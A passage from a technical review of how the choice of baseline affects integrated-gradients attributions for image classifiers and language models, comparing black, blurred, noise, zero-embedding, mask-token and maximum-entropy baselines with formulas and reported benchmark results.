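One can also compute the attributions for black and for white and average them, since no pixel matches both. This helps less than one might expect. In a linear model, a channel with weight w and value v gets wv with the black baseline and w(v − 1) with the white one. The average is

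$$\frac{wv + w(v-1)}{2} = w\Big(v - \frac{1}{2}\Big)$$

which is exactly the attribution for a mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels now get nothing. In a neural network, the average gradient usually differs between the two lines, and grey pixels do get some attribution. But if the two gradients have the same sign, the two attributions have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The mean-colour baseline gives every pixel the average colour of the dataset. This is a sensible guess for an unknown pixel because the average minimises expected squared error. With ImageNet normalisation, this baseline is all zeros. It hides greyish things such as elephants, mice and roads from the attributions. It also limits how far a pixel can differ from the baseline. A white pixel differs from black by 1 in each channel, but no red value differs from the ImageNet average by more than 0.515.

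*Back to the Baseline* (2025), a study of how baselines affect the metrics for evaluating explanations, lists variants including the dataset's median colour, a random colour and the average colour of the individual image. Using the image's own average tends to hide its dominant colour in the explanation. Sturmfels and colleagues show a goldfinch in front of a green background, and integrated gradients highlights both. A greenish baseline would remove much of the background from the explanation. The heatmap might look better, but it would be less accurate if the network uses the greenery to recognise the bird.

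Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Fong and Vedaldi, who argued that blurring is a natural way to delete part of an image. A blurred baseline represents missing content as missing detail, and keeps the rough layout and colours. Blurring barely changes the pixels in a uniform area, so x_i − x'_i is close to 0 and the area gets almost no attribution, whatever its colour. The interior of the killer whale would therefore still be blank, and edges and fine texture would get more attribution.

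A blurred baseline also requires a choice of blur strength. If the blur is weak, the network may still recognise the object, in which case its outputs for the baseline and the input differ little. A very strong blur leaves little except the image's average colour, which has the disadvantages just described. Even then, a network that relies on colour may still recognise a lemon from the yellow patch that remains.

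A uniform noise baseline sets each channel of each pixel to an independent random value, with all valid values equally likely. It keeps nothing from the original image, and no colour is hidden everywhere. But some pixels match the baseline by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline has a 10 per cent chance of falling within 0.05 of a mid-range channel value. A heatmap made with one noise image therefore has randomly scattered gaps, which change with each new noise image. Averaging the attributions over several noise images fills the gaps. In a linear model, though, the average over many noise images approaches w(v − ½), the same result as a mid-grey baseline.

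The assumption that pixels are independent is also unrealistic, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, point out that, for a network trained on photographs, uniform noise is as much an outlier as a black image. They doubt that any fixed baseline works for every input and stays close to the data.

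A Gaussian noise baseline can be independent of the input, as in *Back to the Baseline*, or a noisy copy of it. Sturmfels and colleagues make the copy by adding noise to the input and clipping the result to the valid pixel range. Missing content then means uncertainty about each pixel's exact value. With little noise, the network still recognises the object. If it gives the noisy copy a probability of 0.88 and the original 0.90, only 0.02 is left to divide among the pixels. The standard deviation is also meaningless without the pixel range. A value of 1 is invisible if pixels range from 0 to 255 but obscures the image if they range from 0 to 1.

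When the baseline is the input plus noise, the difference x_i − x'_i is the noise with its sign reversed, so it is positive as often as negative. In a linear model, each pixel's attributions therefore average to zero over many noise images, however important the pixel is, apart from the effect of the cut-off. In a network, the remaining average comes from changes in the gradient around the input. It can still produce a clear heatmap, but it doesn't measure how much a pixel contributes compared with its absence.

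To address the matching problem, Sturmfels and colleagues construct a maximum-distance baseline, the valid image that differs most from the input. On a scale from 0 to 1, every value above 0.5 becomes 0 and every value below 0.5 becomes 1, so each channel differs from the baseline by at least half the range. But a dark bird against a bright sky becomes a white bird against a black sky, with its outline fully visible. Sturmfels and colleagues conclude that this baseline does not really represent missing information. It can also give nearly identical pixels opposite attributions. A value of 0.49 has a baseline of 1 and a difference of −0.51, while a value of 0.51 has a baseline of 0 and a difference of +0.51, so with equal gradients their attributions have opposite signs. Heatmaps of absolute values, such as those of Sturmfels and colleagues, do not show this.

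*Back to the Baseline* adds several ways of scrambling the input. One is to shuffle the pixels, either across the whole image or only within small areas. Another is to break the image into wave patterns (its Fourier components) and randomly swap their strengths or their positions. The study uses these methods to replace parts of an image when testing explanations, but the scrambled images could also serve as baselines. Shuffling all the pixels keeps every colour but destroys the shapes, so it suits a user who wants to know what the arrangement of the pixels contributes. It is a poor choice for a network that identifies classes by colour.

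### Comparisons on real networks

Sturmfels and colleagues compared their baselines on Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 photographs that it classified correctly. For each baseline, they ranked the pixels by attribution, removed the highest-ranking ones and measured how fast the logit of the correct class fell. A faster fall counts as a better ranking. They removed pixels in two ways, by replacing them with a mean value and by blurring them. Uniform noise and a set of training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well, but only when they removed pixels by blurring.

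That exception points to a weakness of the comparison. A pixel that hardly changes when blurred has little effect in the test and also gets little attribution from a blurred baseline. The ranking therefore matches the test results partly because both use blurring to represent missing content. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether a uniform noise baseline would likewise benefit from a test that replaces pixels with noise.

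They also ran a test that removed a box around the centre of mass of each heatmap. All baselines performed about equally well and only slightly better than a random heatmap, possibly because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. They did not name a best baseline.

Goh and colleagues ran the kind of test that Sturmfels and colleagues had in mind. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks, they replaced the 30 most important patches of each image with random noise. They scored each baseline by the area under the curve of the falling output, where lower is better. On DenseNet121, a black baseline scored 23.63, a single noise image 21.51 and an average over 20 noise images 21.43. On ResNet152, the figures were 22.87, 21.05 and 21.02. Nearly all the improvement came from the first noise image. Noise beat black, but because the test also used noise to replace the patches,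 it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with another replacement.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Guided Integrated Gradients* by comparing attributions with regions that people had marked. Their score measures how well the attributions separate marked pixels from the rest, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. They tested integrated gradients with three baselines: black, the average of black and white, and the average of two random images. The table also includes their result for a simple edge detector, which does not use the network.

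| Images | Black | Black and white | Two random images | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.610 |
| Open Images photographs | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 | 0.606 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 | 0.643 |

Random images did best on both sets of ordinary photographs. Averaging alone doesn't explain this, since the black and white method also averages over two baselines. On the retina images, the order is reversed and black did best, as expected if black is never evidence there. However, this set contained only 165 images. On Open Images, another large photo collection, even the best baseline did no better than the edge detector. Agreement with human markings is also an indirect measure of whether an explanation is correct. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct explanation would highlight the water and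 score badly.

Recent results confirm that the choice of baseline matters but differ on which is best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines with 500 ImageNet photographs on ResNet18, a small network from 2015. It scored the pixel rankings with DiffID, which is higher when restoring the top-ranked pixels raises the output quickly and deleting them lowers it quickly. The study compared ordinary integrated gradients with two methods that take other paths from the baseline to the input. Guided integrated gradients (Kapishnikov and colleagues) first moves the pixels to which the output is least sensitive, and spectral integrated gradients adds coarse structures before fine ones.

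| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With the straight-line path of ordinary integrated gradients, a blurred image scored nearly twice as high as the zero image. This fits an earlier comparison described in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, in which mean images and mean colours did better than zero. But each of the three methods had a different best baseline, and for the spectral method it was the zero image, so a result for one path may not hold for another.

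The baseline can change which method appears better. In the spectral study, guided integrated gradients clearly beat the ordinary version with the zero image but lost to it with the blurred input, even though both methods used the same baseline in each comparison. This weakens a common defence of the black default, which Myana and colleagues use when they argue that their comparisons between methods hold because all the methods share one baseline.

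Myana and colleagues tried twelve other baselines on ResNet101 and on EVA-02, a more recent transformer network. They report that uniform colours gave results close to those of zero, while other kinds of baseline differed more. However, they ran this test only with their own method, which divides each change in the output according to the squared gradients and does not multiply by x_i − x'_i, so a black pixel can receive an attribution from a black baseline. Ordinary integrated gradients does multiply by this factor, so it gives no attribution to pixels that match the baseline's colour. We therefore can't assume that different colours would give similar results with ordinary integrated gradients.

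## Language models: empty text, zero embeddings, padding and mask tokens

A text baseline for integrated gradients must have a vector at every token position, so it can't be an empty string, the obvious counterpart of a blank image. The usual candidates are a vector of zeros, the embedding of a special token such as padding or a mask, and the average embedding.

### Why an empty string does not work

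The baseline must have the same shape as the input. Llama-3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, receives a 12-token prompt as 12 embeddings of 2,048 numbers each. An empty string has no embeddings, so it can't be subtracted from the input, and there is no straight path between the two to integrate along. Removing the tokens one at a time doesn't help, because the output changes in jumps and has no gradient with respect to the number of tokens.

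An empty string would not be neutral either. With no tokens, a language model has no position from which to predict. Many models put a start marker before every text, and given only this marker, they predict a next token based on how documents in the training data begin. They therefore favour words that open titles and first sentences. If the start marker alone were the baseline for explaining why a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the comparison would partly measure how often documents begin with "Paris", which has nothing to do with the prompt.

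A baseline that fills every position usually still leaves some tokens unchanged. In their translation experiment, Sundararajan and colleagues set all embeddings to zero except those of the start and end markers. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an all-zero input. Tokens left unchanged get no attribution, so the explanation covers only the tokens that the baseline replaces. If a prompt asks whether a film review is positive, for example, one could keep the question and replace only the review. The attributions would then explain the effect of the review, given the question.

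One technical reason to keep the start marker is that replacing it can disturb the whole network, even though the marker contains no information about the text. Most language models today are transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different tokens. The disturbance can occur because many of these layers give the first tokens a large weight regardless of their content, a phenomenon known as an attention sink.

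### The 2017 argument for zero embeddings

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero embedding baseline for text. They acknowledged that it does not correspond to any valid text, whereas a black image is a valid image. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so an embedding with a norm of zero would represent a word with no importance.

This makes sense for the networks they studied. Their question classifier was a convolutional network, which multiplies each embedding by learned weights. Halving an embedding halves the word's contribution to that multiplication, and a zero embedding contributes nothing. But the argument concerns an unimportant word in an otherwise normal sentence, while the baseline removes every word at once. The argument therefore doesn't imply that the network's output for an all-zero input is neutral.

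Transformers break the link between length and importance, because they normalise vectors before using them. Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma use RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its components:

$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{m(x) + \varepsilon}}, \qquad m(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2$$

Here d is the number of components, γ is a vector of learned scaling factors, ⊙ multiplies component by component, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a baseline of zeros, the points on the line from the baseline to the input are αx, which are shrunken copies of the input. Shrinking the vector by α shrinks its mean square by α², so

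$$N(\alpha x) = \gamma \odot \frac{\alpha x}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 m(x) + \varepsilon}} = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{m(x) + \varepsilon/\alpha^2}}$$

The result now depends on α only through the ε term. For example, if the scaling factors are 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become about (0.85, 1.13). Layer normalisation, which BERT and many other models use, subtracts the mean from each component and then divides by the standard deviation. Shrinking the vector shrinks these differences and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the result is again the same apart from the effect of ε.

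The vector's original size determines how close to zero it must come before ε matters. The table gives the root mean square of the normalised vector for ε = 0.00001 and scaling factors of 1. In one column the original embedding has a root mean square of 1, and in the other it has 0.02, a common value at the start of training.

| α | Original size 1 | Original size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
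| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

As the word's embedding shrinks, the normalised vector stays close to its full value for most of the path and collapses near the baseline. If the word faded evenly, the figure at α = 0.5 would be 0.50.

This also affects the accuracy of the calculation. If the target output equaled the figure in the table, 20 evenly spaced steps starting at α = 0.05 would give a total attribution of about 0.005 for the larger embedding, even though the output rises from 0 to 1, because nearly all of the rise happens before the first step. For the smaller embedding, the same steps would give 0.83 instead of 0.99. A completeness check reveals the error, and adding steps near α = 0 reduces it.

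### Residual connections and position embeddings

Shrinking an embedding does change a real transformer's output, because not every path through the network normalises it. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, a residual connection carries the embedding past the first attention layer without normalising it. If N is the normalisation and A is the attention layer, an embedding x leaves this step as x + A(N(x)). Scaling x by α changes the result to αx + A(N(x)), ignoring the small constant ε in the normalisation. The attention layer therefore still processes the complete sentence, and only the direct copy of each word gets weaker.

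Suppose that at α = 1 the direct copy and the attention output are equally long and at right angles, so each accounts for half of the squared length of their sum. At α = 0.1 the attention output accounts for 99 per cent, and the next normalisation scales the sum back up to full size. The network then processes an unusual mixture of signals rather than a sentence whose words are gradually disappearing.

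BERT adds a position embedding to each word's embedding before the first normalisation. If only the word embedding shrinks, the word fades out, because the position embedding keeps its size. If the two embeddings start at equal length and at right angles, the word accounts for 50 per cent of the sum's squared length at α = 1, 20 per cent at α = 0.5 and 1 per cent at α = 0.1. But if the whole sum shrinks, normalisation undoes the shrinking. BERT normalises the sum before any other layer uses it, so even the residual connections carry the normalised vector. Users of BERT therefore need to know which of these vectors their software interpolates. Llama, Qwen and Gemma encode positions inside the attention layers instead of adding position embeddings, so the question does not arise for them.

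RMS normalisation returns zero when its input is exactly zero, and Llama models have no biases, so an all-zero input makes every layer return zero and every logit 0. All 128,256 tokens in Llama-3.2's vocabulary then have the same probability, about 0.000008, which makes this baseline perfectly neutral by the uniform definition. But for embeddings of size 1, the first attention layer already receives 95 per cent of the normalised sentence at α = 0.01. Checking the output at the baseline would not detect this, because the output is neutral only at α = 0.

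### How zero embeddings perform on recent language models

Liu and colleagues looked at the gradients along the line from a zero baseline to the input. In their example, Llama-3.2 predicts a person's politics from a short description, and the word "Columbia" should account for the prediction "liberal". The gradient at the full input highlights "Columbia", but integrated gradients attributes much of the prediction to tokens at the start of the text.

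Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the steps near the baseline, where large gradients dominate the average. At α = 0.01, these gradients were concentrated on the earliest tokens and fell roughly exponentially with token position. They attribute this to attention sinks, which dominate when the input is almost empty. In the middle of the line, the largest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and".

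Normalisation can account for at least part of their size. If the output depends on an embedding only through its normalised version, then F(αx) = F(x) wherever ε is negligible. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

$$\nabla F(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla F(x)$$

The gradient at α = 0.01 is then 100 times as large as at the full input, even though the output is the same at both points.

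Liu and colleagues scored each token by the length of its attribution vector rather than the sum of the vector's components. A token with components 3 and −3 has a sum of 0 but a length of about 4.2. Under the same assumption about normalisation, changing the length of one token's embedding does not affect the output, so the components that this token receives at each step add up to zero but still count towards the length. Residual connections make the cancellation incomplete, but some of the excess credit for early tokens may still come from using lengths. Using lengths also gives up completeness.

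Liu and colleagues then ran a deletion test on six models, using 1,000 passages for each of two tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a story passage in one task and the last word of an English translation from German in the other. The researchers replaced the top-ranked 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. In the table, a more negative score means a larger fall and a better ranking. Gradient times input uses the same zero baseline as integrated gradients but takes the gradient only at the full input, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of averaging along the line.

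| Model | Stories: integrated gradients | Stories: gradient times input | Translation: integrated gradients | Translation: gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.36 | −1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.87 | −1.36 |
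| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.34 | −1.17 |

On the Qwen models, averaging made almost no difference. On the Llama and Gemma models, it usually made the ranking worse and took 20 times as much computation. The exception is Gemma-3 4B on translation, where integrated gradients also beat all three methods that Liu and colleagues propose. Those methods use only the gradient at the full input, and the best of them did significantly better than the best established method in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

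The test replaced tokens with zeros, which should favour a method with a zero baseline. When Liu and colleagues repeated it with padding tokens, the exception disappeared. For translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients scored −0.42, gradient times input −0.43 and the best of the new methods −0.48. There is therefore little evidence that a zero baseline works on these models. However, all the results used 20 steps and vector lengths instead of sums, so a more careful calculation could still do better.

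### Padding, unknown words and average embeddings

A padding token at least has an embedding of its own. Software uses padding to make all the texts in a batch equally long, and normally tells the attention layers to ignore it. A padding baseline is unsatisfactory whether or not the attention layers ignore it. If they do, the baseline is in effect an empty text, and there is nothing to interpolate because attention to a position is either on or off. If they process the padding, the network receives a vector it has had little or no training on. In their second deletion test, Liu and colleagues had the attention layers process the padding, which preserved the length of the text and the position of every word.

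Padding tokens also differ between models. Llama and Gemma have a separate padding token, but Qwen uses the token that marks the end of a text. A row of these end markers carries a signal, because they separate unrelated documents in training. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid using start and end markers as fillers because they can act as attention sinks, but Qwen's padding token is an end marker.

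Older models often have an unknown-word token, which replaces any word outside the vocabulary. Its embedding is trained on real sentences, so the network has learned how to process it. But it represents a rare word, perhaps a name or a misspelling, so a sentence made only of these tokens resembles foreign-language text more than an absence of text. Llama and Qwen don't need such a token because they can build any string from smaller pieces.

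The average embedding is the text equivalent of the mean-colour baseline. One can average over the vocabulary, which counts a rare word as much as "the", or over the words of a dataset, which gives common words most of the weight. Normalisation makes the result hard to interpret. For example, if a vocabulary has two words with embeddings (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0), which keeps only the component they share. After RMS normalisation, that component is 0.45 in each word but 1.41 in the average, so the network receives the shared feature at about three times its normal strength.

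### Mask tokens

A mask token marks a position whose word the model has to predict from the context. BERT's training selected 15 per cent of the tokens in each text for prediction and replaced most of those with a mask. The model therefore learned to treat a mask as a word it has no information about, which is close to what a baseline for text should represent.

A fully masked baseline is very different from the text BERT was trained on, in which most words were always visible. Fine-tuning the model for a task such as classifying reviews can also change the meaning of the mask token, because the fine-tuning text normally contains no masks.

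*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns to restore texts in which masks have replaced some of the tokens. For each training text, the procedure picks a noise level t between 0 and 1 and masks every token with probability t, so the training data ranges from intact texts to fully masked ones. The model has therefore learned to handle a baseline made entirely of masks, as well as any mixture of words and masks.

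Standard autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, normally have no learned way to represent a missing word. Madsen and colleagues note that zero vectors and random tokens are out of distribution for these models. When one of these replaces a word, the change in output may therefore reflect the model's response to unfamiliar input rather than the word's contribution.

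Steerling-8B solves only part of the problem for integrated gradients. Training covers words and masks but not the vectors halfway between a word's embedding and the mask's, and those are what the straight line passes through. Madsen and colleagues avoid the line altogether. They replace one token at a time with a mask and take the change in the logit as that token's attribution:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

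where ℓ_y(x) is the logit of the output token y, and x_{∖i} is the text with token i masked. They criticise gradient methods, including integrated gradients, on the grounds that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know what would happen without the word. Integrated gradients partly answers this objection by collecting gradients all the way to the baseline, but completeness guarantees only the total. An individual attribution need not equal the effect of removing that word.

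The other limitation is that the model has to be trained with the mask. Madsen and colleagues write that one can also introduce masks when fine-tuning an existing model, though with weaker guarantees. As with McCloskey and colleagues' neutral molecule, the explanation then applies to the fine-tuned model, not the original.

### A test with planted shortcuts

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared several of these baselines on text classifiers. The models are now old, but the researchers knew which tokens should get the credit, which is rare. They invented new tokens and inserted them into existing texts so that the tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token counted only if another special token was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

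They planted each shortcut in two datasets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. The altered texts added 20 per cent to each dataset. A model trained on the mixture classified new texts containing the shortcut almost perfectly, while a model trained only on the original data did no better than chance, so the planted tokens were the only useful evidence in those texts. The score is precision, the share of planted tokens among the one or two top-ranked tokens, depending on how many the shortcut needs.

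Bastings and colleagues tested integrated gradients in eight configurations, varying the target output (probability or logit), the baseline (zeros or a special token) and the number of steps (100 or 1,000). The special token was the unknown-word token for an LSTM, an older network that processes text word by word, and the mask token for BERT. They also report results for padding. The table gives the average precision over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, with logits as the target output. The last row is for a simpler method, which ranks tokens by the length of the gradient at the input and needs no baseline.

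| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask token | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, padding | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |

Zeros were the best baseline on the LSTM, the type of network used in Sundararajan and colleagues' translation system. On BERT, zeros had only half the precision they had on the LSTM. The mask token did much better than zeros on BERT, as expected if a learned state of missing information makes a better baseline. Using the length of the gradient worked far better still and identified nearly every planted token.

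The averages combine very different results. With the mask baseline, precision on BERT was 0.99 for a single planted token in long film reviews, but 0.47 for an ordered pair in the Wikipedia comments. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the mask baseline's average from 0.65 to 0.43 with 100 steps and 0.46 with 1,000. In most other configurations, the extra steps changed almost nothing.

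On BERT, the zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine combinations, whether the target was the probability or the logit. Averaging the gradient over 1,000 points therefore did not improve precision over using a single gradient at the input. This exact match is surprising for a nonlinear network, so the zero-baseline figures for BERT deserve some caution. All results also come from a single training run per model.

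The gradient's length can identify a word that matters, and Bastings and colleagues recommend it for someone who only wants to know whether a classifier like BERT relies on a suspicious word. It can't replace integrated gradients in every task, though. Because it is never negative, it doesn't show whether the word counted for or against the prediction. It also doesn't divide the output among the words.

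### Keeping the path close to real text

Because a text baseline has to be artificial, two later methods change the path instead. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that runs close to real words lying between the input word and the baseline. From "terrible", for example, the path might pass near "bad" and "poor". It usually can't pass through these words, because the method requires every component of the embedding to move in only one direction along the path, so the method shifts the intermediate points until they meet this condition.

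Completeness still holds in principle, but each word follows its own path, and all the words move at once. As a result, every intermediate vector may be close to a real word while the words together make no sense. The path also ends at the same baseline, so any problem with that baseline remains.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) addresses the nonsense sentences by moving each word in turn from the baseline to its real embedding while leaving all the others in place. The network therefore always receives a nearly intact sentence. Enguehard also recommended the mask token over padding as the baseline for models that have learned to use one.

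Leaving the other words in place has a consequence that follows from completeness. Only word i moves, so the attributions of its components add up to the change in output along that word's path:

$$\sum_{j} \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here x_{∖i} is the text with word i replaced by its baseline. If the baseline is a mask and the target output is a logit, this is exactly the attribution that Madsen and colleagues use. Calculating it requires two runs of the model and no gradients. The path affects only how a word's attribution is divided among the components of its embedding, and few users look at that division.

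The attributions of different words no longer add up to F(x) − F(x'). Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 1 for "negative" if it contains "awful" or "terrible", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both words, masking either one leaves the score at 1, so both get an attribution of 0. If instead the score is 1 only when both words are present, each gets 1, and the attributions add up to 2. Ordinary integrated gradients, with a baseline that masks both words, would divide a total of 1 between the two words in both cases.

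Both papers report better results than ordinary integrated gradients on sentiment classifiers such as BERT. Discretized integrated gradients preserves the total attribution but not the meaning of the sentence, and sequential integrated gradients does the reverse.

### Evidence in favour of integrated gradients

Some results on modern language models are positive. In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to change a model's behaviour, for instance to make its answers more truthful. They attribute the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a worse one, using a neutral embedding such as zeros or a mask as the baseline. They find the tokens that most favour each answer, replace them with the baseline and record how the model's internal activations change. From 50 examples, they derive a vector for each layer and add it to the activations whenever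 the model generates text.

To test whether the attribution method matters, they selected the tokens for Llama-3.1-8B in four ways: with integrated gradients, at random, with the gradient at the input, and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The table gives percentage accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, which cover truthfulness, toxic language and faithfulness to a given text.

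| Selection of tokens | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Gradient at the input | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, integrated gradients had the best average and beat the gradient at the input on all three tests, contrary to most of Liu and colleagues' results. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Nguyen and colleagues explain a difference between two answers, so anything that affects both equally cancels, possibly including much of the influence of attention sinks. They also sum the components of each token's attribution instead of taking its length, and they use only 5 steps for this model. If these steps are evenly spaced and end at the input, the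 first is at α = 0.2, far from the region where Liu and colleagues found the worst distortions. Using so few steps approximates the integral crudely, but avoiding that region might make the result more useful for ranking tokens.

Higher accuracy on this test shows that the selected tokens were useful for steering the model, but it does not establish that their attributions were correct. Even random selection raised average accuracy from 50.08 per cent without steering to 52.81 per cent. The test also uses only the three top-ranked tokens on each side, so errors in the rest of the ranking do not affect the result.

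Nguyen and colleagues also used integrated gradients to steer models that take both images and text, where the baseline has to replace the embeddings of both image patches and words. The hallucination rate of one such model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, fell from 0.624 to 0.514. However, they compared attribution methods only on text, so it is unclear whether another method would have worked as well for images. They list the choice of baseline as one factor that can affect the quality of the attributions.

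## Computing a baseline with a neutral output

When none of the usual baselines gives a neutral output, one can compute an input that does. The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an image until the output is neutral. Each step measures how far the output is from neutral, computes the gradient of that error with respect to each pixel, and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

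### Adjusting a black image

Lerma and Lucas started from a black image, because VGG19's output for it favours classes such as "matchstick". They wanted equal probabilities for all C classes and a result that stayed close to black, so they minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

$$\lambda \max_c \left|p_c(x') - \frac{1}{C}\right| + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{MSE}(x', x_{\text{black}})$$

The first error is the largest difference between any class's probability and 1/C. The second is the mean squared difference between the baseline's pixels and black pixels. The weight λ was 0.9. For the first error, the largest difference worked better than the mean squared error or cross-entropy, a standard training loss. One can replace 1/C with other targets, such as the class frequencies.

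For the computed baseline, the probabilities ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0036. The most probable class fell from 76 times the neutral value of 0.001 to 3.6 times, but the least probable class was still at a tenth of the neutral value. The loss barely penalises such low probabilities, because even a probability of zero is only 0.001 below the target. Someone who explains log-probabilities may therefore prefer a loss that penalises them more.

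The baseline still looked black. Its pixel values lay between −5.0 and 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the negative ones are darker than any real image can be. Compared with a black baseline, x_i − x'_i therefore changes by at most about 2 per cent of the pixel range, and a black object remains almost identical to the baseline. The sum of the attributions changes more, from 0.824 to at least 0.896 for a photograph of a matchstick with a probability of 0.90.

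Lerma and Lucas compared heatmaps for one photograph before and after the adjustment and found minimal differences, although one heatmap looked slightly sharper. They made the heatmaps with their own method, RSI-Grad-CAM, which integrates gradients at a hidden layer, so the comparison doesn't directly show how the adjustment affects pixel attributions.

### Maximising entropy

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, by Hanxiao Tan, drops the requirement to stay close to a particular image. The baseline is the input for which the model's prediction has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

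$$x' = \arg\max_x H\big(p(x)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is 0 if one class has a probability of 1 and reaches its maximum, log C, if all C classes are equally probable. In a three-class model, logits of (2, 0, 0) give an entropy of 0.67, compared with a maximum of 1.10. The formula doesn't involve the image being explained, so one search per model is enough.

Tan argues that explaining a model requires a baseline that is uninformative for the model, whereas a black image is uninformative to people and an average image is uninformative relative to the data. For example, a black image is decisive evidence for a classifier that separates black images from white ones.

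To test the idea, Tan created tables of data in which only some features determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. A two-layer network learned to classify the data perfectly. Tan then tried every baseline value in the valid range, using the same value for all features, and compared the attributions with the correct explanation. The best value was close to the one with the highest entropy. This is good evidence for the principle, but only for very small inputs.

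The correct explanation for MNIST digits is unknown, so Tan approximated it by combining 17 attribution methods, weighted by their scores in a deletion test. Tan then looked for the grey baseline value whose attributions ranked the pixels most similarly to this combination. In two networks, the best value was almost the same as the one that maximized entropy, which was near zero. In two others, the entropy-maximizing value was far from zero, and the best values shifted towards it without matching it exactly. Zero may therefore work as a baseline only where it is close to neutral. However, the 17 methods included integrated gradients, so the comparison was not independent.

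Tan also compared baselines with a deletion test on 10,000 digits and 1,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR10. The test replaces pixels that have positive attributions and measures how much less certain the model becomes. The table gives average scores; higher is better. Tan computed two versions of the maximum-entropy baseline, one with the same value for every pixel and one without restrictions.

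| Baseline | MNIST, fully connected network | MNIST, convolutional network | CIFAR10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Blurred input | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, single value | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, unrestricted | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| None (random ranking) | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

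The unrestricted version was clearly best only on the simplest network. On the convolutional network, it did worse than a baseline of zeros. On ResNet18, Gaussian noise, which needs no search, scored slightly higher, even though the test replaced pixels with those of the maximum-entropy baseline, which should have favoured that baseline. Tan considers the difference insignificant.

### The neutral input nearest to the average

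Many different baselines can usually maximise entropy. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, while equal probabilities for 1,000 classes impose only 999 conditions. If a neutral image exists, it normally belongs to a family of neutral images with about 149,500 dimensions. The starting image and step size determine which member of this family the search returns, so two users can get different explanations from baselines whose outputs have the same entropy.

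One remedy is to choose the most typical neutral input. Hentschel defines it as the neutral input nearest to the average input $\bar{x}$:

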